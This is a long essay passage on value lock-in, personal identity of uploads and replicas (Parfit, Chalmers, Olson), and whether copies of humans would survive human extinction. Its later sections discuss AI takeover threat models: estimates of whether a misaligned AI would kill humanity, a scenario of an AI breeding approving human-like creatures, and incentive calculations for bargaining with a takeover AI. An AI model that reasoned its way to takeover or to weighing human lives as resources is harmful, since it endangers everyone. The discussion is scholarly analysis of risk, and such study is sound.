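Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* tried to design something looser than a singleton. One suggested giving each lineage one vote and one basic income however many copies it contained, so that making more copies would bring no political power and each lineage would have to support its own members. Another objected that less efficient lineages would still have to defend their share against force, hacking, persuasion and political pressure. The first replied that a monopoly of power would enforce the law, and the second pointed out that this was a singleton again.

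### Could anyone lock in a set of values?

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a point after which the long-run future of some feature of the world is much less uncertain. It concludes that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for millions of years and plausibly trillions.

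In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could try to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. As later versions learned and changed, the power would reload the original to check whether they were still faithful. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court has to interpret the American constitution.

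Emulations could have the same effect. In MacAskill's example, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would never die, so he would need no successor, and without outside interference the regime could last indefinitely. Digital people might also edit themselves. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith and give himself a wish never to undo the change.

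Rulers wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty. Ten such rounds cover 10,230 years. If each round has a 5 percent chance of failure, the regime has a 60 percent chance of lasting through all ten. If the chance of failure starts at 5 percent and halves each round, the regime has a 90 percent chance of never failing. Its long-term survival therefore depends on whether the risks keep falling, and no government has kept them falling for long.

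Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), about an earlier book by MacAskill, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders, but their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but it "consistently rots". He thinks a permanent takeover would require one AI to improve itself extraordinarily fast and far outpace everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even that AI would face alien rivals in about a billion years.

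However, none of Hanson's examples could reload its founders. If the East India Company could have restarted its first directors every year and let them dismiss anyone who disagreed, it would probably have changed more slowly. The weak point in MacAskill's scheme is that the reloaded founders might change their views as they learned about the present. Madison, for example, would need a long course in modern history before he could say whether a law on AI agents respected his constitution, and the course might change his mind about the constitution.

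Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. To keep competition from changing values, a government must be strong enough to stop people from reproducing, inventing or leaving as they please. He thinks values would converge much faster under such a government than under the competition it was meant to prevent. Carlsmith shares the worry, and compares such rulers to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. But he still thinks the best futures would need to restrain competition a good deal, at least from locusts.

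The two also differ about how much drift to accept. Hanson expects evolution to keep changing his descendants, "including as needed their values" (*Earth a status report*), and he doesn't regard this as a disaster. In the essay that the reading group reprinted, he compares people who reject such descendants to parents who disown a child without first trying to understand its life.

### Preserving a mind or freezing it

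To protect human minds, a government could require every lineage to keep its original snapshot, ban running any copy that had drifted too far from it, and send inspectors to check. Slightly stricter rules would also forbid improvement. The teacher's copy would then be safe from competition, but every January it would be reset to its original snapshot, the mind of an eighty-year-old in 2030.

A looser rule might let each new version run if the previous one approved of it. This allows improvement but doesn't limit the total change. If each round replaces a random 2 percent of the copy's preferences, and each version approves the next, only 13 percent of the original preferences will remain after a hundred rounds.

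Requiring approval from the 2030 snapshot instead would limit the total change. It would also rule out any improvement that the teacher couldn't understand and accept after an afternoon's briefing. A longer briefing would let her judge more improvements, but several years of lessons about the twenty-third century might change her values before she answered.

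## Is a copy that has been changed many times still the person who died?

Several years of lessons about the twenty-third century would change a living teacher's values too, and nobody would say the lessons had killed her. Her copy is a less obvious case, because it might not be conscious, or it might be conscious but somebody else. Even if it is somebody else, she might have had as much reason to care about its future as most people have to care about their own old age.

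A copy could have a mind like the original's without being the same person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kind of experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

### Would the copy be conscious?

Philosophers who hold a biological theory of consciousness think only living things can have experiences. Functionalists think the right causal organisation is enough, whatever it runs on. Chalmers defends functionalism with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The man behaves as before, since every remaining neuron receives the signals it always did. If his consciousness disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded gradually, he might at some stage see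 only black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. He concludes that the man stays conscious to the end, and that a good enough emulation would be conscious too.

A biological theorist can accept that the man's experience would fade. His speech depends on the signals, so he would go on describing colours whether or not he saw any. This position is coherent, but it means that people can be badly wrong about what they are currently experiencing. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents leaned towards Chalmers' view of brain simulations.

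The argument doesn't apply to replicas, because no part of a language model takes over the job of a particular neuron. A replica of the teacher might well say that it was conscious, but it learned to talk from people who say they are conscious. Schwitzgebel (2026) devotes a chapter of *AI and Consciousness* to this "mimicry argument". When builders design a system to reproduce the outward signs of a mind, those signs stop being good evidence of one. A replica might still have experiences, but we can't find out by talking to it.

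### An emulation started once and left alone

Suppose technicians scan the teacher's preserved brain in 2125 and start a single, unchanged emulation. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, sets out the main views about whether she would be alive again. He starts with two meanings of "the same". Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a white ball painted red is the same ball but looks different. The teacher's family might agree that the emulation is exactly like her and still wonder whether it is her.

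On the bodily view, a person survives only as long as enough of their brain remains the brain of a living person. Scanning destroys the teacher's brain, so the emulation would be a new person with her memories.

On the psychological view, she continues if her memories, intentions and character carry on in a chain, each stage growing out of the last. Supporters disagree about what must cause the chain. If the cause must be a living brain, the emulation is not her, but it can be if any reliable cause will do. Parfit prefers this wider version, and compares the emulation's memories to the images from an artificial eye. If the images are as good and as dependable as those from a natural eye, the owner has lost nothing, even if someone refuses to call this seeing. The ninety-five years in storage need not matter either, since a watch that spends a month in pieces at a repairer's is arguably still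 the same watch.

Others think that being the same person depends on something beyond any facts about brains and memories, perhaps on having the same soul. The emulation would then either be the teacher or not, and no one could tell which by examining it.

Parfit denies that there is any fact about whether such a copy is still the person who died. He imagines a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover the case, nothing settles whether this is the same club or a new one just like it, even if everyone knows exactly what happened. Parfit thinks questions about people can be empty in the same way. Once the family know how the technicians made the copy and what it remembers, they may know everything there is to know, and only have to choose how to describe it. In *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky thinks a digital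 copy of him would "sort of" be him, and that the answer makes little difference to how such copies would affect the world.

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* shows how philosophers answered in 2020, in the latest PhilPapers survey:

| Question | Answers they accepted or leaned towards | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| What makes someone the same person over time? | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further fact 15% | 1,615 |
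| Does someone survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter? | Survival 35%, death 40% | 1,575 |
| Does someone survive if a digital emulation replaces their brain? | Survival 27%, death 54% | 1,016 |

The psychological view is the most popular among philosophers, but far fewer of them think that people survive uploading. Doubts about consciousness may explain much of the gap. Only 33 percent leaned towards functionalism, and 67 percent thought that there is no understanding in the "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a program's rules. Fewer philosophers would probably have said that people survive if the uploading question had mentioned a century in storage or later editing.

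### The case for the body

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson argues that uploading could never move a person into a computer. He holds that people are material things, and that a material thing can survive having all its parts replaced gradually but not all at once. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, because a telegraph moves information, not matter. A scan of the teacher's brain likewise leaves all her matter behind. If she was a living organism, she was once a microscopic embryo, which is not true of any computer in 2125.

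Some supporters of uploading reply that a person is a pattern, which can pass from a brain to a computer. Olson compares such a pattern to the text of *Moby-Dick*, which thousands of printed books share. The text never changes, whereas people do, for example when they fall asleep and wake up. A person could instead be one instance of a pattern, as a single printed book is, but that doesn't explain how the person could get into a computer.

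This is a strong objection to calling people patterns. It is weaker against the view that people are material things of an unusual kind, which can survive a complete change of matter if their psychology continues. Olson replies that this view only asserts what its supporters need to show. But his own rule, that no material thing can survive such a change, rests mostly on examples such as shoes, which have no psychology.

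Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscience researcher at MIT, raises a more personal objection in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* She thinks she is her body as much as her thoughts, and doubts that she would be alive in any meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer. A virtual body might answer part of this objection, but she also values her connection to the natural world.

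Chalmers thinks that replacing a living brain gradually would be the safest way to upload it. If surgeons replaced 1 percent of it each month for a hundred months, it would be hard to name the month in which the patient died. He then imagines them doing it in hours, minutes and finally seconds, and asks why replacing everything at once would be different. A pessimist can answer that the stages in between preserve the person, just as a ship can survive having its planks replaced one by one, but a new ship built to the same plan is a different ship. The teacher can't be uploaded gradually, because she will be long dead when the technicians scan her brain.

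### Two copies with equal claims

Technicians could also start two emulations from the teacher's scan. Both would remember her life and would have got those memories in the same way, so nothing could make only one of them the teacher. They can't both be her, because one person can't be two people. Olson argues that if neither is her, a single emulation can't be her either, since the technicians would make it in exactly the same way.

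The usual solution is to say that a copy is the original person only if it has no rival. Olson thinks this rule is arbitrary, and it has odd results. In the earlier example, the teacher's trustee kept an improved copy running and occasionally started an older version for an afternoon. Under this rule, the improved copy would stop being the teacher when someone on another continent started the older one, even though nothing had happened to the improved copy.

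Chalmers considers a rule that identifies a person with their closest continuer, which would favour a living original over any upload. The rule doesn't settle which of two equally good copies is the person who died. He thinks the best reply for someone who believes in uploading is Parfit's, that a person who divides is not identical to either result, but each result preserves everything that matters in survival. A court would still have to decide which copy owns the dead person's property.

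In Olson's second puzzle, two societies devoted to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein each have the same scan of his brain. The British society wants to question a replica, because interrogating the man himself would be cruel. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract tourists. But both societies would have to do precisely the same thing. Olson concludes that something must be wrong with the idea of uploading. Someone who agrees with Parfit could say instead that the societies are describing the same outcome in two ways. Either way, the British plan wouldn't prevent any distress, since the replica would find the questions just as distressing as Wittgenstein would.

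Parfit agrees with the philosopher Bernard Williams that fifty replicas of Greta Garbo at thirty would be like fifty examples of one type. Loving the type would be unlike ordinary love, which depends on a shared history. The teacher's descendants would probably become attached to the copy that had come to their weddings, and would not accept a new one from the same snapshot as a replacement.

### A lineage after a thousand edits

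Parfit distinguishes two relations between earlier and later stages of a mind. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief or trait, and it comes in degrees. He calls it strong when there are at least half as many direct links as hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can hold over any length of time, even when no direct links remain between the two ends.

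Suppose that each revision of the teacher's copy keeps a random 99 percent of the links to her that are left. After n revisions, the share remaining is

0.99ⁿ

Every version is strongly connected to the one before, so the chain back to the original is unbroken. Her trustee could protect some connections from editing, such as her love for her children and her memories of the classroom. If the protected share is c and each new version keeps 99% of the other connections, the total share remaining after n versions is c + (1 − c) × 0.99ⁿ.

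| Revisions | Links left, none protected | Links left, 30% protected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 70 | 49% | 65% |
| 230 | 10% | 37% |
| 460 | 1% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 30% |

If the copy started with 5,000 links to the teacher and nobody protected any, a thousand edits would probably leave none.

Ordinary ageing breaks psychological links too. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) points out that a middle-aged man may overlap psychologically with both his childhood self and his elderly self, even if the elderly man remembers nothing of his childhood. Nobody has counted such links, but suppose an eighty-year-old woman still has 20 percent of her links to herself at twenty. She has lost about 2.6 percent of the remaining links each year, so a revision that breaks 1 percent of them equals about four and a half months of ordinary life.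 At that rate, she would be down to 1 percent after about 170 years, which is longer than people live but possible for a copy.

The cause of the changes is also different. On the strictest version of the psychological view, a person's character can change radically with age and still be continuous, but not if somebody tampers with the brain to make an unwanted change. Parfit thinks it matters whether the person would welcome the result, but that the cause doesn't matter in itself. If hypnosis rid him of his laziness, his fear of flying and his memories of a wretched life, he would lose many psychological links and might be glad of it. The teacher might also be glad of repairs to her ageing memory, but she could hardly welcome a thousand edits whose results she couldn't foresee.

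To test whether continuity matters once connectedness has gone, Parfit imagines knowing that in two days he will remember only what happens tomorrow. His memories would form an unbroken chain, yet most people would deeply regret losing all their earlier memories. In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit suggested that connectedness was more important than continuity. By 1984 he knew of no argument for ranking either above the other.

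Parfit also imagines people who reproduce by splitting in two, like amoebae. The first is Eve, and the fiftieth in line is Quinquagesima. Each remembers most of her predecessor's life, but Quinquagesima has none of the memories or traits that set Eve apart. She has inherited only general abilities, such as how to speak and swim. Parfit calls her one of Eve's "descendant selves". In his 1971 essay, he compares the distance between such people to that between a man and his great-great-grandson.

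Even copies in a lineage that never splits can be described as ancestors and descendants. Parfit's last example is a world of everlasting people whose direct psychological links reach back only about five hundred years. If one of them mentions having explored the Himalayas, listeners can't assume that the speaker remembers the trip or has anything in common with the explorer. Similarly, a heavily edited copy in 2700 might say "I taught in a primary school" without remembering a single lesson. It would be clearer to say that an ancestor did. On this view, the late copies are the teacher's descendants, and she has not survived in them.

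Chalmers allows for more change. He thinks it would be reasonable to say that he had survived if engineers overhauled his mind one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at every stage, even if he ended up with a wholly different cognitive architecture. This matches how people talk about growing up. But his view sets no limit on the total change, so the teacher could survive as a mind that keeps nothing of hers except its ancestry. Calling the later copies her descendants acknowledges that ancestry without suggesting that she is still there.

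Someone who shares Olson's view would say that the teacher was gone before the first edit. They could still call the emulation her descendant in a looser sense, as they would call a child. After a thousand edits, the two sides would agree that the mind running is not the teacher, and would disagree only about whether she was ever in the computer.

### The same letters and a new model every decade

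Now suppose a company deletes the teacher's replica every ten years and builds another from the same letters with a better language model. Changes don't build up as they do when one replica is edited repeatedly, because each new replica is built directly from the letters. But this also means that the replica of 2230 doesn't descend from the replica of 2220, so the two are more like siblings.

Chalmers suggests that a superintelligent AI might come close to rebuilding a dead person from records, such as Einstein, if it had detailed brain images and extensive video. Someone who thinks that people survive uploading could regard the result as Einstein waking from a long coma. The teacher's letters contain far less information, so the company would have to fill in most of her mind with guesses.

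One of Parfit's examples shows why even a correct guess is not a memory. A climber is knocked unconscious in a fall, and his companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He is not remembering it, even though it was real, because the apparent memory comes from what his companion told him. A replica is in a similar position with everything that comes from the dead woman's letters. On a very permissive theory, a letter might count as an unusual way of passing on a memory. But if the model correctly guesses that she forgave her brother, the guess is not a memory even on that theory, because her letters would have been the same if she hadn't forgiven him.

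The company could let each new replica read its predecessor's conversations. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks chatbots have only this kind of textual continuity, even within one conversation, and that it isn't the right kind to make a lasting person. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They argue that the character a user talks to emerges from the exchange, as the user and the model each predict the other, and is not inside any one model. On one theory of mind, the character really has beliefs and desires if describing them is the most efficient way to predict the conversation. It can then persist even when several models take turns producing its words.

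Keeling and Street argue that this is plausible but leave open whether the underlying theory is true. If they are right, a character might continue from one decade's replica to the next. But that character would still not be the teacher, because it would have begun in conversations after her death and her descendants would have helped shape it.

### What she had reason to care about

Parfit could not prove that people have a special reason to care about their own futures. If there is no further fact, one might conclude that they have no such reason, which he calls the Extreme Claim. The Moderate Claim is that connectedness and continuity are reason enough. He found both claims defensible and could refute neither. He reports that he cared less about his own future after he stopped believing in a further fact, but still cared much more about it than about a stranger's.

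If the Moderate Claim is true and the cause of the links doesn't matter, the teacher has about as much reason to care about an unaltered, conscious emulation as about herself a year from now. That reason would weaken as revisions removed links, unless she valued what replaced them. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a dilemma for transhumanists, who hope to become much more than human. Transhumanists have to explain why anyone should want to survive as something so different, if a person is only a pattern, or how anyone could survive as that, if a person is more than a pattern.

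In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 percent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be two hundred years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The survey's author found this baffling. People who answer a cryonics survey are not typical, and probably few of them pictured two hundred years of changes to the copy.

A person can also want a copy for reasons that don't depend on surviving as that copy. Parfit notes that someone might want a double to finish his book or look after the woman he loves, without expecting to feel the double's pain. Similarly, the teacher could want a replica to comfort her children even if she was sure that it would not be her and would feel nothing.

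Chalmers points out that people's views on these questions already affect what instructions they should leave with a preserved brain. If the teacher agreed with Parfit, she might ask her trustee to edit slowly, protect the memories she valued most and keep the original snapshot. If she agreed with Olson, she might leave the money to her grandchildren instead.

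## Would copies of humans still be made if no humans were left?

A trustee can follow the teacher's wishes only while other people run the power stations and make new disks. If a plague killed everybody in 2150 and no AI could keep the machinery going, running copies would stop within days, when the electricity failed. Frozen brains would thaw within months, once the liquid nitrogen around them had boiled away. Ordinary disks would hold their files for years or decades. Microsoft expects data written into quartz glass by a method it has developed to last ten thousand years, but somebody would still have to build a machine to read it.

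Copies would therefore go on being made only if something else took over the work. Emulations might do it themselves. Otherwise AI systems would have to do it, and they might keep human minds because they cared about humans or had some use for them.

### Copies in charge

Emulations would have a strong motive to maintain the machines they run on, since they would die without them. At first there would be too few emulations to do this. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, while the chipmaker TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people. If the cost of running an emulation fell from $40,000 an hour to $10, the same spending would support about eight million. With robots to do the physical work, that might be enough to run mines, power stations and chip factories. A smaller group would need AI to do most of the work, and would survive only if the AI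 stayed loyal.

Emulations could go on copying and improving one another for as long as their industry lasted. The only originals left to scan would be any preserved brains still in storage. Emulations could also create new people by simulating the growth of a brain from an embryo, but these would be human-derived minds, not copies of anyone.

All this requires emulations to exist before the humans die. If AGI comes first and takes over within a few years, only replicas and frozen brains may be left.

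### AI that cares a little

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares humans to horses in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Cars put most horses out of work, and those that remain are mostly kept because people like them. Soares agrees that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would not kill them, but he thinks nobody knows how to build one.

Christiano replied beneath the essay that an AI might spare humanity even if it cared about people only very slightly. He guessed that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see and honouring gods they don't believe in. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 percent, mainly because AIs might kill people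 while fighting for control.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an AI would probably give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach if it kept people physically alive, mostly because it would have to slow its industrial expansion by some weeks or months. If it kept them only as uploads, it might give up about a trillionth.

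Storage would be a tiny part of this. In 2017, the geneticists Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored data in DNA at a density of 215 petabytes per gram. At 4 petabytes each, eight billion people come to 32 billion petabytes:

32 billion ÷ 215 ≈ 149 million grams

That is about 149 tonnes, roughly the weight of a large blue whale.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about an 80 percent chance that a small motive would be enough to save humans from the AIs' industry. Together, these give a roughly 70 percent chance that humans would be saved in this way. After adding the other dangers, he estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs (those whose aims go badly against their developers' intentions) would have a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. But he doesn't count people as dead if they agree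 to uploading, or would accept it on reflection, so humanity might survive by his definition even if no living human bodies were left.

One commenter objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 percent of the pantry with apples. Even a billionth of the resources an AI could reach might be a galaxy, and the AI might prefer the galaxy to keeping humans alive. Greenblatt answered that minds need not work like this, since even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The disagreement is over whether AIs would share this reluctance to destroy what already exists. Training on human writing makes that more likely, but it is hard to be confident about minds that nobody has built yet.

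AIs that cared even a little about humans would also protect brains already in storage. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, an essay on brain preservation, says AIs might develop "a kind of affection for humanity" and keep people in some form, but warns that the change could still be catastrophic.

An AI might also like something about humans without liking humans as they are. Soares thinks this moderately likely. He suspects that such an AI would build an improved imitation, much as people who love nature might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues, an AI kills humanity and then breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices all day, approving of everything it does. They resemble humans about as closely as corgis resemble wolves. An AI with the same preferences and a stock of brain scans could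 edit the scans until the copies approved of it too. The teacher's lineage might then go on for millions of years, with the AI improving only her tendency to approve.

### AI that does not care but has a use for human minds

Soares's main argument is that an AI that doesn't care about human lives would burn the biosphere for fuel or block the sunlight by building around the sun, and would want to stop people from creating a rival AI. He thinks any one of these would be enough to kill everyone.

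An indifferent AI would have little reason to delete a stored scan of a human, because the scan contains almost no fuel, needs no sunlight and can't build a rival while it isn't running. But the AI would need a reason to make the scan, and another to run it.

In the same ending of *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the dead and store the results for study or possible revival. Kokotajlo and his colleagues add in a footnote, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died." But at 16,000 microscope-years per brain, the estimate for a fast version of expansion microscopy, scanning eight billion brains would keep a billion microscopes busy for 128,000 years. The AI could preserve the brains chemically and scan them later with better machines, but it would have to reach most of the bodies within hours of death. If its only purpose were to gather information, it would probably keep just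 a sample of the brains.

An AI might use copies of humans to **study history**. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say an AI is very unlikely to care about preserving its history. They think that if it did, it might keep human brains "in amber" or a digital record of where people's atoms used to be. They mostly expect it to kill everyone without doing either.

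An AI could also have a practical interest in history. If it expects to meet aliens one day, humans are its only example of a species that evolved, built a civilisation and created AI. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, writing as an AI that cares nothing for people, says it would keep them "in some form" until it was sure they were no help, because doing so would take so few resources. *Message to Any Future AI* similarly argues that humans may be worth more to an AI than their atoms are.

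Predicting human behaviour is useful only while there are people alive. An AI planning a takeover might want good models of a few presidents and generals, but it would have no use for the models once those people were dead.

One objection to both uses is that a capable AI could get the information without running a person. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that an alien that wanted to learn as much as possible from someone would probably take them apart and scan them, so curiosity would keep people alive only if the alien could not simulate them well enough. The same reasoning applies to the scans. An AI that wanted to know how people behave in a famine could run a few thousand emulations once, record the results and fit a model to them that needs much less computing power. It might never need to run the emulations again.

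The objection is weaker for questions that nobody thought to ask the first time, so an AI would have a reason to keep the scans even after making the model. The objection therefore counts heavily against running human minds for long periods, but only a little against storing them. An indifferent AI that kept copies as historical evidence would also have no reason to improve them, because it would want the evidence unaltered.

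### Selling scans to someone who cares

**Trade** avoids this objection, because a buyer might want the people themselves. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares granted that an AI might plausibly save human brain-states and sell them to aliens. He hadn't mentioned this earlier because people who ask why an AI would kill them usually aren't asking about that possibility.

The AI might have to wait a long time to sell its scans to aliens. *AI 2027* supposes that there are probably no aliens within about fifty million light years. Even if they and the AI were already expanding towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would take about twenty-five million years to meet. The aliens would then have to verify that the scans were real. A superintelligent AI could presumably invent plausible humans, and buyers who couldn't tell the difference wouldn't pay much extra for real ones.

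David Matolcsi proposes a stranger trade in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). A civilisation like ours that built AI safely and spread across much of its universe could run many simulations of worlds where an AI is about to take over. It would give ten real planets to any simulated AI that spared its humans. An AI that took over in our world could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare people.

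Matolcsi would give a smaller reward, two planets, to an AI that found it necessary to kill everyone, but that saved uploads of them and ran these in a virtual world. He would want assurance that the uploads had experiences like the original people's.

His prices have an awkward consequence. Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in a test. Suppose that sparing humanity costs it one planet if the world is real, and that running the uploads costs a thousandth of a planet. Its expected gains, in planets, are

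sparing everyone: 10p − (1 − p)

running uploads: 2p − 0.001(1 − p)

Sparing everyone is the AI's best choice only if p is above about 11 percent. If p is between 0.05 and 11 percent, the AI does best by killing everyone and running the uploads, assuming it can claim the smaller reward without showing that the killing was necessary. If p is below 0.05 percent, it does best by keeping nothing. Anyone who made such an offer and wanted living people to survive would have to pay much less for uploads, or nothing.

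It is doubtful that the offer would work, however large it was. Matolcsi quotes Soares's reply that humanity's chance of building AI safely might be like that of winning 75 coin tosses in a row. If quantum events split the world into branches, the successful branches would be about one part in 38 billion trillion, and everything their people owned might not buy a single star for the humans in the failed branches. Matolcsi answers that the odds are surely better, particularly if counted from two hundred years ago rather than today. One commenter pointed out that AIs could run simulations too. If AIs win more often than humans do, they can easily outnumber the human tests with simulations in which sparing people earns nothing. Another commenter doubted that the survivors would keep the promise, comparing it to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books.

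### Bostrom's simulation argument

The tests that Matolcsi imagines are a special case of what Bostrom called ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation recreates the lives of people like its forebears. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom asked what share of all people with experiences like ours live in such simulations. His formula is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

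- **f_sim** is the fraction of all such people who are simulated.
- **f_P** is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive until they have enormous computing power.
- **f_I** is the fraction of those survivors that are interested in running ancestor simulations and able to do so.
- **N_I** is the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

The 1 stands for each civilisation's own real history. Bostrom assumes that each simulation contains about as many people as a real history does, so the number of people cancels out.

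N_I, the average number of ancestor simulations run by civilizations interested in running them, could be very large. Bostrom's higher estimate for simulating a brain is 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and at fifty years each, their lives total 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds, so simulating all their brains would take 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to simulate the mental life of everyone in history in about 15 microseconds.

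Suppose that 10 percent of civilisations survive, that 1 percent of the survivors are interested, and that each of these runs a million simulations. The product is 1,000, and f_sim is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9 percent. To bring f_sim below half by changing only the level of interest, fewer than one survivor in 100,000 could be interested. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

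1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to get such computers.
2. Almost none of those that do run simulations of their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

He thought it sensible, given how little anyone knows, to divide one's belief roughly evenly among them.

The argument therefore doesn't imply that anyone will simulate humans. The second possibility is that nearly every civilisation able to do it chooses not to, perhaps because it can learn about the past with fewer resources or thinks the practice is wrong. Someone who is confident that they live in the original history should expect ancestor simulations to be rare, because civilisations either die out first or lose interest. The argument also depends on the assumptions that simulated people would be conscious and that people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone with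 experiences like their own.

Bostrom's first possibility is that humanity goes extinct before reaching a posthuman stage. But an AI that replaced humanity could run the same simulations, and the people in them would count in his argument in the same way. If f_P, the fraction of civilisations that reach that stage, includes those that leave a capable AI behind, human extinction caused by AI would not lower it. The answer would then depend on f_I, the fraction of those civilisations interested in running such simulations, and therefore on whether the AIs have any use for simulated humans.

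### Rerunning the past to bring back the dead

An ancestor simulation needs people with minds like ours in a world like ours, but they need not be copies of anyone who ever lived. Even a simulation that began with an almost perfect model of Earth in 1900 would soon fill up with people who never existed in the original world. The schoolteacher exists because one particular sperm out of many millions reached one egg, and a delay of a minute would probably have given her parents a different child.

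To recreate her and not a stranger, the simulators would need to know the exact state of the world at some earlier time and how every later chance event turned out. Nobody will ever know all of that. The alternative is to search for simulated histories that end with the surviving evidence, such as her emails, her relatives' DNA and the register of the school where she taught.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined superintelligent archaeologists who could measure buried objects atom by atom to reconstruct the long dead, and use immense simulators to revive whole populations. In *You Only Live Twice*, the futurist Alexey Turchin suggests that an AI could simulate all of humanity at once, using every archive, photograph and DNA sample, and then copy people out of the simulation into a better life. Simulating everyone together would help because other people's records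 also contain information about the teacher. If a pupil's diary records that she cried in class one day in 1991, the AI could rule out any history in which she didn't.

The main objection is that a vast number of different pasts would leave exactly the same evidence. A rough calculation shows how many. Suppose that the teacher's inner voice ran at 100 words a minute for sixteen hours a day over eighty years. That makes 2.8 billion words, or about 17 billion bits at one bit per character. Her own papers might hold 35 million bits, like Richard's. If everyone else's records and a perfect understanding of human nature supplied 99 percent of her thoughts, about 170 million bits would still be missing. The number of inner lives that fit the evidence would then be

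2¹⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which has about 51 million digits.

Physicists generally think that the laws of nature never completely destroy information, so the missing bits probably still exist somewhere, but no one can recover them. The light that left her classroom window in 1985 is now more than forty light years away, and nothing can overtake it. The heat from her brain has spread among more air molecules than anyone could track.

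One way around the problem is to simulate everyone who could have existed. The physicist Frank Tipler predicted in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that computers would do this near the end of time, when a collapsing universe would give them unlimited power. In 1998, astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes the collapse he needed look unlikely. Even if computers did simulate every possible person, there would be no way to tell which one was the teacher.

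Another option is to lower the standard and accept any reconstruction that satisfies everyone who knew the dead person, on the grounds that nobody else could call it wrong. This would make the task far easier, but the standard seems too weak to show that the person has been brought back. If nobody remembered them, any stranger with the right name would pass.

More careful simulators might keep a million of the best-fitting histories. They would then have a million schoolteachers who had all written the same letters, and no evidence could show which, if any, matched the real one.

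## Would it be good for this to go on, and who should be able to stop it?

If simulated people can be conscious, simulators who kept a million versions of the schoolteacher would have made a million people, and would owe each one decent treatment whether or not it matched the original. Nobody can wrong a replica that feels nothing, so the only interests at stake there are those of the dead woman and of the living people who talk to the replica or hear about it.

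### More life, and more time to think

Karnofsky assumes in his 2021 essay that digital people would be conscious and have human rights. He says they would not age and would not have to go hungry or suffer from cancer, and that a well-designed virtual world could make assault impossible because its software would never transmit the signals of a punch.

He cares less about escaping death than about what people could learn. Today, someone who wonders whether years of meditation would do them good has to guess from the experience of people unlike them. A digital person could have a copy try it at high speed and see how the copy turned out. Copies could also hear the same argument from speakers who seemed to differ in race or sex, to test whether that changed their conclusions. Others could spend years on a question such as what they want from life, then report back. A civilisation that did this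 before making permanent decisions might make better ones.

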